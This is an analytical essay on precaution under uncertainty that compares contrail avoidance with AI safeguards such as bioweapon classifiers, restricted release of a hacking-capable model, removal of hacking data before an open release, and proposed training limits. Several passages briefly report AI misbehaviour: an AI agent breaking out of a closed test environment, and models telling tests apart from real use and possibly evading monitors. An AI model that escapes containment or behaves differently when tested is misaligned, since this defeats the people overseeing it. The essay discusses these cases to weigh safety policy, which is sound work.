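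This gives both sides less room for extreme arguments. Supporters can't use contrails to justify any cost, however high, such as that of grounding the world's aircraft, but they don't need to. Worldwide avoidance would cost an estimated $732 million a year, which is less than 1 percent of the highest damage estimate and well below the central one.

The possibility that global warming could do unlimited harm doesn't by itself justify avoiding contrails, because the CO2 from detours adds to warming too. If each unit of warming did ten times as much damage as economists expect, contrails and the extra CO2 would both do ten times as much harm. Avoidance would still help the climate only if it prevented more warming than it caused. The prospect of a climate catastrophe therefore makes the money spent on detours less important, but it doesn't reduce the risk that a detour based on a bad forecast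 will cause more warming than it prevents.

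## What do AI developers already pay to avoid harms they cannot measure?

The harm from AI has no such obvious upper limit. A model's help with making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks could contribute to a catastrophe, or it could add nothing to what people can already do. Since 2025, several developers have paid for precautions before finding out which is true. They have published a lot about the tests behind these decisions but much less about what the precautions cost.

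### Filters against biological weapons

Anthropic decides which safeguards a model needs by comparing its abilities with a set of thresholds. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model crosses the weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model must have stronger protections, known as ASL-3, if it crosses this threshold or if Anthropic has not yet determined that it is well below it.

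Anthropic was in that position with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on proxy tests for weapons work, and some outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic would have needed more time to establish whether the model had crossed the threshold, because models take longer to evaluate as they approach it.

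Anthropic said it added the safeguards early because it wanted them ready before a model definitely needed them and expected to improve them through use. It could remove them later if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, but it could not undo any help the model had already given an attacker.

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, language models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers and block a narrow range of content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Experts had told Anthropic that most of the danger lies in help with long processes that take repeated questions, so the classifiers are not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up. Vetted organisations can get exemptions for legitimate research.

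When Anthropic released Opus 4, it described the classifiers' extra computing only as "moderate". It said they would inevitably block some harmless requests, but expected these false alarms to affect only a small part of the traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), the research paper behind the system, reports that an earlier version increased computing by 23.7 percent and refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. Anthropic reduced false alarms significantly before releasing Opus 4, and said that September that it had halved them again since May. These reductions give some support to its argument that starting early would make the safeguards better.

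ASL-3 also includes more than 100 security controls to stop outsiders from stealing the model. Anthropic's announcement gives no price for these, and no estimate of lost sales or delay.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on computing for a model. Classifiers that increased this by 23.7 percent would add $237 million. If they removed half of the risk, the break-even harm would be $474 million a year. For an attack that did $1 trillion of damage, the classifiers would be worth their computing cost if the yearly chance of the attack without them were above about 1 in 2,100. That threshold seems low, but without a record of similar attacks, no one can tell whether the true chance is above it.

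OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run code for its users. It gave the system a "High" biological rating, which is meant for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results were mixed, and OpenAI acknowledges in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this.

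| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| Ten biology questions that need a thorough literature search | 4 correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Better than earlier models, but below the median expert's score of 42% |
| Virology troubleshooting | No better than earlier models, though all of them beat the human average of 40% |
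| Designing new biological threats | No significant help beyond existing resources |

Seven specialists also spent three to five hours each with a version that had no safeguards. They thought it could greatly speed up the work of people with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could set back a partly trained attacker by months.

OpenAI based the rating partly on the trend: its previous models were already close to the threshold, and the company believed that several recent improvements, though each looked minor, could together take a model across it. This reasoning avoids the mistake Stefánsson described, in which people ignore each small increase in catastrophic risk and end up accepting a large one.

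Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that he couldn't be sure the model would help a novice, but that releasing it without extensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers.

OpenAI's safeguards include a fast automatic filter that checks every conversation for biology. If it finds any, a slower reasoning monitor decides whether the answer is safe to show. In tests, the filter caught 96 percent of biology-related content, and 26 percent of what it flagged was about something else. Those false alarms mostly waste computing, because the reasoning monitor then checks the conversation. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 84 percent of the dangerous content, and 35 percent of what it flagged was safe. OpenAI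 accepted these false alarms because it would rather block some safe answers than miss dangerous ones.

These percentages don't measure how often the system blocks safe requests in normal use. Dangerous requests are probably very rare, and the rarer they are, the larger the share of blocked requests that are safe. If 1 in 100,000 requests were dangerous, and the system caught 84 percent of those but also blocked 1 in 1,000 safe ones, then out of 10 million requests it would block 84 dangerous ones and about 10,000 safe ones. To decide whether that is worthwhile, OpenAI would have to estimate both the harm from a dangerous answer and the loss to a user whose safe request is blocked.

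Neither company has learned much since then about whether its precaution was necessary. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of its next major model, GPT-5, the same rating, again without definitive evidence. The absence of an attack doesn't show whether the precautions were necessary either. If the yearly chance of an attack without safeguards were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 99.9 percent chance of a year with no attack even if the safeguards did nothing.

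### Restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public, because it considered the model dangerously good at hacking. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The implied rule is to give defenders a head start. Unlike a filter, this kind of delay can also reduce the harm from other developers' models, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that has been repaired.

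The programme included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The computing probably cost Anthropic less than that, since credits are normally valued at the price customers pay. But the figure doesn't include the sales Anthropic gave up by not offering the model to everyone else, which Epoch AI doesn't estimate.

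In *5 Takes on Mythos*, the blogger foxphilip found opinions about the possible harm ranging from hundreds of billions in damage to the claim that small, freely available models could do similar things. Spending $100 million would break even if it reduced the chance of $100 billion in damage by 0.1 percentage points. But if the sceptics were right, the programme would have prevented very little.

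Epoch AI tried to narrow this range by looking at two skills a hacker needs: finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months.

On newer and harder tests, Mythos Preview was clearly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. Some sceptics had argued that the two models performed about equally well, and noted that GPT-5.5's release had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of these comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

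The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Recorded serious flaws across 21 major organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing also gave companies far more money to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantage is probably that it saves people time, because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter.

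Even a precise measure of a model's hacking ability wouldn't show how much damage the model would do. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But as Quinn reported for the news site Digit, the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The damage from a public release would depend heavily on whether it could.

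Epoch AI's estimate is more useful for judging how long the restriction could help. If other developers kept to the trend, they would match Mythos Preview in about seven months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, so it was about four months behind Mythos Preview. Companies had to repair their software within roughly those four months to get the full benefit of the head start.

In June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. Fortune (2026) reported in July that access to Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, was still restricted.

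Sending a flagged request to a weaker model rather than refusing it should make each false alarm less harmful, because the user gets a worse answer instead of none. Suppose a refusal costs a legitimate user $10 on average and a weaker answer costs $1. The developer could then accept ten times as many false alarms for the same total loss, and set the filter to catch more of the dangerous requests. But this works only if the weaker model can't give much dangerous help.

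### Removing hacking material before an open release

When Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone could download and run it. Filters and restricted access were of little use, because a developer can't recall a model once its weights are public, and users can remove its safeguards. Moonshot therefore tried to make the model itself less capable of hacking.

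Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed hacking skills improving as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach them. The skills came partly from security-related text in the general training data and partly from security exercises later in training. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks, then compared the released model with a version trained with the security material left in. Each model had up to three attempts to write a working exploit for each of a set of recently disclosed flaws. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

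| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But they removed only a sixth of the model's improvement on K3, which would have been 57.2 percentage points without them.

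The reduction in harm is hard to estimate and could be much smaller than the drop in the score, because an attacker may need only one working exploit and can make more than three attempts or train the downloaded model further on hacking material. The cuts also matter less if attackers can use DeepSeek's model instead. By Moonshot's figures, publishing the uncut version would have raised the best open model's score in the table by only 4.8 points.

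Moonshot justified its decision by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. It doesn't want open models to push the limits of hacking ability, and it says that closed models at least three months old are still better at hacking than K3.1 Pro. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. This rule is practical because a developer can follow it without estimating the size of the harm. But it sets no fixed limit, because the level of hacking ability it allows rises whenever closed models improve.

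It is unclear how much the cuts reduced the model's performance, if at all. Maier describes no similar comparison between the two versions on ordinary programming, where a loss would matter most to customers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7 percent on a demanding programming test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent, so any loss was small enough to leave the model competitive.

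In December, the British government's AISI published an outside assessment of how capable the released model still was. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on new simulated networks. They did about equally well on three of the networks, though neither completed the hardest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open model to reach this level. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had found its predecessor, Kimi K3, well below the leading closed models.

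Moonshot could still say that it had not pushed AI hacking ability beyond what already existed, since Mythos 5 dates from June and is no longer Anthropic's most capable model. The uncut version might also have done better. But Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. So even after Moonshot's cuts, anyone could download abilities in November that Anthropic had paid to restrict in April.

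This also limits what Anthropic could have gained. In July, AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability, and its later tests suggest that the gap has changed little. Restricting a model can therefore give defenders some extra months, but it can't keep the ability from others for long.

### Protecting models that may not be conscious

Developers who try to protect AI models from suffering don't know whether the models can suffer, whereas a biological attack or a cyberattack would have obvious victims.

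In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end a conversation with a user who keeps being abusive. That November, it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly in case the models have interests that matter. It said it was highly uncertain whether they do. Neither announcement stated the cost, but both measures are probably cheap, since few conversations are abusive enough to qualify and storing weights costs much less than running a model.

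The usual argument for such measures is that a developer wastes some resources if it protects a machine that can't suffer, but may cause suffering on an enormous scale if it neglects one that can and runs a great many copies. By this reasoning, developers should take inexpensive precautions once the probability that a model can suffer exceeds some threshold. The philosopher Jonathan Birch avoids giving a number for the threshold and asks instead whether the chance would be "irresponsible to ignore".

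In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) objects that a threshold is useful only if people can tell which side of it a model is on. He assumes that a being's interests count morally only if it is sentient, meaning conscious and having experiences that feel good or bad. Researchers disagree about what counts as a sign of consciousness and whether signs that work for animals apply to machines. Some think that only living things can be conscious. If the threshold were 1 percent and serious estimates ranged from 0.01 to 20 percent, developers could not tell whether a model was above it. McClelland doesn't expect research to narrow the range much, because science has made so little progress in explaining why any physical process produces experience.

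He makes a similar objection to a stricter proposal to avoid creating any AI whose consciousness is uncertain. People disagree about which models those are. Some are confident that today's language models are not conscious, while others think the question is open.

McClelland's objection works against a single threshold for every precaution, but it is weaker against a separate break-even test for each one. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent harm of size S if the model is sentient. It is worthwhile if

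probability of sentience > C / S

If S is 100,000, the same range of estimates gives clear answers for some precautions.

| Cost of the precaution | Break-even probability | Decision if estimates range from 0.01% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | Act |
| 1,000 | 1% | Depends on whose estimate is right |
| 30,000 | 30% | Don't act |

People whose estimates of the probability of consciousness differ by a factor of 2,000 could therefore still agree to a precaution if it were cheap enough. But they would also need a rough estimate of S, how much a sentient model would suffer in an abusive conversation, and nobody knows that or how to compare it with human suffering. McClelland also points out that even low-cost precautions can add up to a serious loss for beings that certainly can suffer.

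A developer also cannot be sure that a precaution helps, because a model's good and bad states, if it has any, may be quite unlike ours. Ending a conversation could do nothing for the model or interrupt something it would have preferred to continue.

McClelland proposes setting consciousness aside and asking whether a model has valenced states, meaning states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. As a comparison, he says sharks lack the cells needed to distinguish colours, so we can rule out that they experience colour without knowing whether they are conscious. Similarly, a model with no valenced states can't suffer, whichever theory of consciousness is right, so its developer doesn't need to take precautions.

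If a model probably has valenced states, the developer must again choose between protecting every such model, which could be expensive, and estimating the chance that each one is conscious. McClelland therefore recommends not building such models.

That could cost far more than the precautions it replaces. Researchers have reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "functional emotions", and that language models tend to leave certain kinds of conversation when they can. McClelland warns that a model might behave this way only because it has learned to imitate people or is playing a role. But if such findings are evidence of valenced states, his rule could prohibit many models companies sell today.

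He accepts that the rule might deprive people of the benefits of advanced AI, but he thinks critics should have to show that progress depends on models with valenced states. Developers could equally ask him to show that it doesn't, a weakness his argument shares with others about the burden of proof. A developer that can't estimate the chance that its models suffer still has a reasonable case for letting them end abusive conversations, since this requires little of the developer and is easy to reverse. It would need much better evidence to justify giving up the models altogether.

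## What do advocates and critics of AI precaution disagree about?

The developers described above mostly chose their own precautions. Governments have to decide whether to require more. Some researchers advise governments to adopt rules to prevent severe harms before anyone can say how likely those harms are. Others expect rules based on guesses about the future to do more damage than they prevent.

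Advocates and critics of AI precaution have contributed to the same report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Stephen Casper, Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor as members of one writing group, and Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser. All four have also written about how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI, and have reached different conclusions.

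### The case for acting early

Bengio and colleagues call the problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may adopt rules that don't work or do harm, and may then find them hard to remove, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so they don't say which mistake is worse.

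Some of their findings do count against waiting, because they suggest that waiting will not by itself produce the evidence. Tests before release don't reliably predict what a model will do in the real world. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep what they know secret. A government that waits a year might therefore learn much less than it expects.

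Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell build on this problem in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Their position amounts to the following rule:

don't demand proof of harm before adopting rules that help people find out about harm

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" argues that requiring strong evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. It also argues that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence to delay regulation. It proposes 15 goals for regulators, including registering models, requiring independent risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers.

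The comparison with smoking is weaker than the proposal for a reporting rule. By the mid-1960s, scientists already had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, whereas the evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is much thinner. Asking for more evidence can therefore be reasonable for AI even if it was a delaying tactic for smoking. But a government can justify a reporting rule without believing that a catastrophe is likely, as long as it believes the information is worth the expense of collecting it, the burden on small companies and the risk of leaks.

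Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that international law already obliges states to act. In simplified form, their rule is

if an activity might cause human extinction, states must reduce the risk without waiting for scientific certainty

The argument has three premises. First, scientists disagree about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but generally accept that it is above zero. Second, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so it applies to AI as well as to the environment. Third, the right to life requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope, so a court might reject the second premise.

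The first premise is too weak to support much by itself, since almost any activity has some chance of contributing to a disaster. Druzin and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This is reasonable evidence that the threat is plausible, but people who agree that something could happen may still disagree widely about how likely it is.

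A legal duty to reduce the risk also does not specify how much a state must do. One government might require companies to report accidents, another might ban large models, and both could say they had acted. The argument is therefore most useful against a government that wants to do nothing.

### The case for restraint

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for restraint in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy as much as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations take much longer to adopt a technology than engineers take to invent it. They think this will give people time to notice problems and respond. They also distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, which they consider too unreliable to guide policy. Their rule is roughly

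prefer policies that do reasonably well whichever forecast of AI is right, and avoid those that do great damage if the forecast behind them is wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the ability to limit and recover from harm after something goes wrong. Better computer security at hospitals and power companies, for example, protects against attackers whether or not they use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are much more critical of attempts to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. They argue that such controls are hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of failure.

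The evidence for their forecast is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. But they find no effect on overall employment so far, which fits the view that the economy changes slowly. Using a chatbot regularly is much easier than reorganising a company around AI.

An invented example shows what the rule depends on. The numbers are losses, so lower is better.

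| Policy | AI is a normal technology | AI can cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict advanced AI to a few companies | 30 | 40 |
| Build resilience | 5 | 60 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |

Resilience has the smallest maximum regret here, at 20, compared with 30 for restriction and 60 for doing nothing. But if every loss in the last column were ten times larger, the maximum regret would rise to 200 for resilience but stay at 30 for restriction. So people who want policies that suit every forecast still have to judge how bad the worst forecast is.

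Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the first row is wrong. If restriction weakens society's defences, the loss from a catastrophe under restriction might be 70 instead of 40. Resilience would then be the better policy in both columns, however large the catastrophe. Much of the dispute is therefore about a difficult factual question, whether restrictions would make a catastrophe less harmful.

Resilience also has a limit, since people can't recover from extinction and may not learn in time from a first disaster that kills millions. It works best against harms that start small or happen repeatedly, such as fraud and most cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues treat it as one of several layers of defence, which seems more sensible than asking governments to choose between resilience and prevention.

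### Rules that produce evidence

Bommasani and colleagues take a position between these two in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025). They want evidence to guide regulation, as the critics of precaution do, but they also want governments to create the conditions for collecting it. Their proposals include encouraging companies to test models before release, making them disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm afterwards and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws. In effect, their rule is

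match the strength of a regulation to the evidence, and use regulation to improve the evidence

Many AI researchers want something similar. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points of agreement among researchers worldwide, calls for more transparency from leading developers and for reporting systems that generate evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A government could adopt these measures without deciding which forecast is right.

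Advocates and critics still disagree about what governments should do before the evidence arrives. Suppose a company reports that its newest model might help someone make a biological weapon, but its tests are inconclusive. Casper and colleagues would be wary of waiting for proof, and Druzin and colleagues would say that states have a duty to act. Under a rule that matches regulation to evidence, a government might require only more tests. Better reporting reveals such cases sooner, but it doesn't settle how governments should respond.

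### Three economic models

Critics of precaution also object that it gives up known benefits to prevent speculative harms. AI already helps in medicine, science and other fields, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives treatments for disease as one reason to keep building smarter models. If precaution delays a treatment, some patients will die waiting for it. Economists have tried to compare such losses with the value of reducing risk.

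In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones models people who divide their income between consumption and spending that lowers the chance of extinction. The right amount to spend on lowering the risk depends on how large the risk is, how much each dollar reduces it, and how highly people value their own future years. Jones estimates that value from what people pay to avoid ordinary risks of death.

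American government agencies value preventing one expected death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average annual US income of about $86,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 5 percent of income a year. Jones also points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. In his model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified under a wide range of assumptions, even if people care nothing about future generations.

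On the same figures, spending one percent of income for a year, or $860 per person, is worthwhile if it lowers each person's chance of death by at least about 1 in 12,000. That reduction seems modest, but nobody knows whether the money would achieve it. Jones has to assume how effective the spending would be, and if the best available measures do almost nothing, the right amount to spend on them is close to zero.

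Losing the benefits of AI can also change whether a precaution is worthwhile. Suppose a one-year delay costs 1 percent of income and also prevents AI from saving 1 in 100 of the Americans who would otherwise die that year. About 0.9 percent of Americans die each year, so the delay would raise the average person's chance of death by about 1 in 11,000. To be worthwhile, it would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 5,700, roughly twice the reduction needed to justify the lost income alone. The objection about lost benefits is therefore serious when a precaution delays useful AI, but it matters less when the money pays for safety research or better security while people keep using AI.

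The other two models concern how quickly people should adopt AI. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology that grows more productive over time. If the technology turns out to be dangerous, the damage is proportional to its productivity, and some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. Society becomes more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster.

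Under these assumptions, the best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Unregulated companies adopt it too quickly because they wouldn't have to compensate others for all the damage it might do. If the possible damage is large, faster technological progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, because it makes the technology more useful in future but also more damaging if it proves dangerous. By waiting, society gives up only today's smaller gains and avoids being stuck with the technology when the damage would be greatest.

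Joshua Gans instead assumes, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), that regulators discover harms by watching people use AI. Delaying adoption then delays the discovery, so in his model it is generally better to adopt AI sooner, find the problems and correct them. The argument is stronger if people can stop using AI when they discover a harm.

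Suppose a technology is 80 percent likely to be safe and 20 percent likely to be harmful. Full use brings benefits of 10 a year. If the technology is harmful, full use in the first year also does permanent damage of 100, and use by a tenth of the population does damage of 10. Once people know whether it is harmful, they either stop using it or use it fully for ten more years. The table shows the expected net benefit.

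| Use in the first year | People learn the truth after a year anyway | People learn the truth only through use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0 |
| One tenth | 79 | 79 |
| Full | 70 | 70 |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence about safety arrives whether or not people use the technology, so waiting is best. In Gans's model, the evidence comes only from use, so people who keep waiting never learn whether the technology is safe and never benefit from it. The two models can therefore support opposite policies even with the same benefits, harms and probabilities. Limited use does well in both cases because it produces evidence while putting few people at risk.

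But limited use protects people only if the damage grows with the number of users. Suppose instead that a single user could cause damage of 1,000, as someone with a biological weapon might. The expected net benefit of use by a tenth of the population would be 1 − 200 + 80 = −119, so it would be better not to use the technology, even if that meant never learning whether it was safe.

AI probably causes both kinds of harm. Regulators can learn about bad medical advice or overreliance on chatbots by watching how people use them, and can change the rules when they find a problem. That fits Gans's model. They can't safely learn about catastrophic misuse this way, which favours slower adoption. But Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning is only partly realistic here, because a few years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety if the models keep getting more capable.

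### A proposed limit on training

In late 2026, two of the leading developers argued publicly about how to put a precautionary rule into practice. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It is a simple function of a number called the loss:

loss = −(average of ln p)

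perplexity = e^loss

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. If every p were 1/8, the model's perplexity would be 8. Better predictions lower the perplexity. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, built on this idea on 30 November. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and follow the rule

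don't go beyond the next limit until you have shown that your safeguards are sufficient

OpenAI would relax its proposed limits on AI as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

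That criticism is partly fair, because a limit without a number or an inspector can't restrain anyone. But the proposal does make the developer responsible for showing that the next step is safe. Altman and Brockman also gave a plausible reason for wanting shared limits. According to Constantin, an AI agent had broken out of a closed test environment, and in September OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. Altman and Brockman said the pause had put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

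Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed shared measures and published his company's loss figures, but identified three problems with using loss as a limit.

First, it misses improvements from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index.

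| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Scores similarly rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, while their losses stayed nearly the same.

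Kaplan's second problem is that companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looked worse while its abilities stayed the same. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that assigns zero probability to any text containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, so it would comply with any limit. An inspector would notice this trick, but companies could probably find subtler ones.

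Third, the limit could backfire. If companies can't improve pretraining, they may do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. This makes the danger plausible but doesn't show that it would outweigh the benefit of slower progress.

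Both sides already accepted some of this. Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues note that he had listed advances outside pretraining among the difficulties. Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against using loss alone, but Pachocki hadn't proposed that.

Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, so AI could improve very suddenly if a company broke the limit or everyone agreed to lift it. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party enforces it, because even a temporary limit allows more time for safety work. They expect that developers could correct the standard after seeing how companies tried to evade it. This argument is persuasive if the standard does improve, but much less so if governments treat a weak limit as a reason not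 to adopt a better one.

Kaplan would add three measures: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent auditors inside the companies. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, a commentary on the exchange, Lorica (2026) similarly thinks monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

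These measures are closer to what people fear, but some of them are harder to define. Anyone can calculate a model's loss on a fixed set of text, but experts may disagree about how much AI has sped up research. Kaplan's evidence against using loss also relies on Anthropic's own capability scores, which outsiders can't easily check. Both companies have a commercial interest in which measure is chosen, so neither should judge whether it has met the limit.

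Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. It also asked Congress to consider making developers wait 60 to 90 days, at first, before they use significantly more capable models to help improve future ones. An inspector could check a waiting period more easily than a capability score, but a fixed wait doesn't guarantee that anyone will have learned enough by the end.

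### Facts, values and the burden of proof

Several of these disputes are about facts. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with supporters of restrictions about whether those restrictions reduce the danger. Gans makes different assumptions from Acemoglu and Lensman about how people learn of harms. Kaplan disagrees with Larsen and colleagues about how much a limit on pretraining would slow AI down and how much it would distort research. Experiments and outside audits could settle parts of this last dispute within a few years, but nobody can run a similar experiment on the chance of human extinction.

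Other disputes are about values. People can agree on every probability and still disagree about how many deaths from delayed treatments are acceptable in exchange for a smaller chance of catastrophe. They may also disagree about whether a company may expose people to a risk they haven't accepted, or how much concentration of power to tolerate for the sake of safety. Jones's model supports substantial spending even without counting future generations, so their value matters less for whether to spend than for how much, such as 1 percent of GDP or 20 percent.

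The remaining disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Altman and Brockman would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient. Critics who want evidence of harm before regulation would require the government to provide it. When neither developers nor the government can prove much, the placement of the burden may determine whether AI is restricted.

Suppose a developer must show that its monitoring system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions. If the system caught every dangerous action in 3,000 independent tests, the developer could claim this with about 95 percent confidence. But the claim would hold only if the tests resembled real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. If the government instead had to prove that a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, its task would be even harder, because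 there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate that chance.

A sensible rule would therefore specify how much evidence is enough and who must provide it. Developers should supply most of the evidence about their own models, because they have access and records, but they should not decide whether it is good enough. Bengio and colleagues found that there is no established way to check, before a release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. The auditors Kaplan wants and the third party Larsen and colleagues ask for could provide this check if they had the power to delay a release as well as inspect the model.

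## Which rules from contrail avoidance work for AI, and which do not?

An auditor who can delay an AI release would still need a rule for deciding when to do so. Researchers have tested several rules on contrails, where the harm is easier to measure. Some also work for AI, but others depend on features of aviation that AI lacks.

| Feature | Contrail avoidance | AI safeguards | Effect on the choice of rule |
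|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the harm | About twice the damage from aviation's CO2 | None that experts agree on | Minimax regret depends on the largest harm considered, and for AI people have to pick that figure with little evidence |
| Repeated decisions | Many flights every day | Millions of conversations, but few releases of powerful models | Averages suit conversations better than releases |
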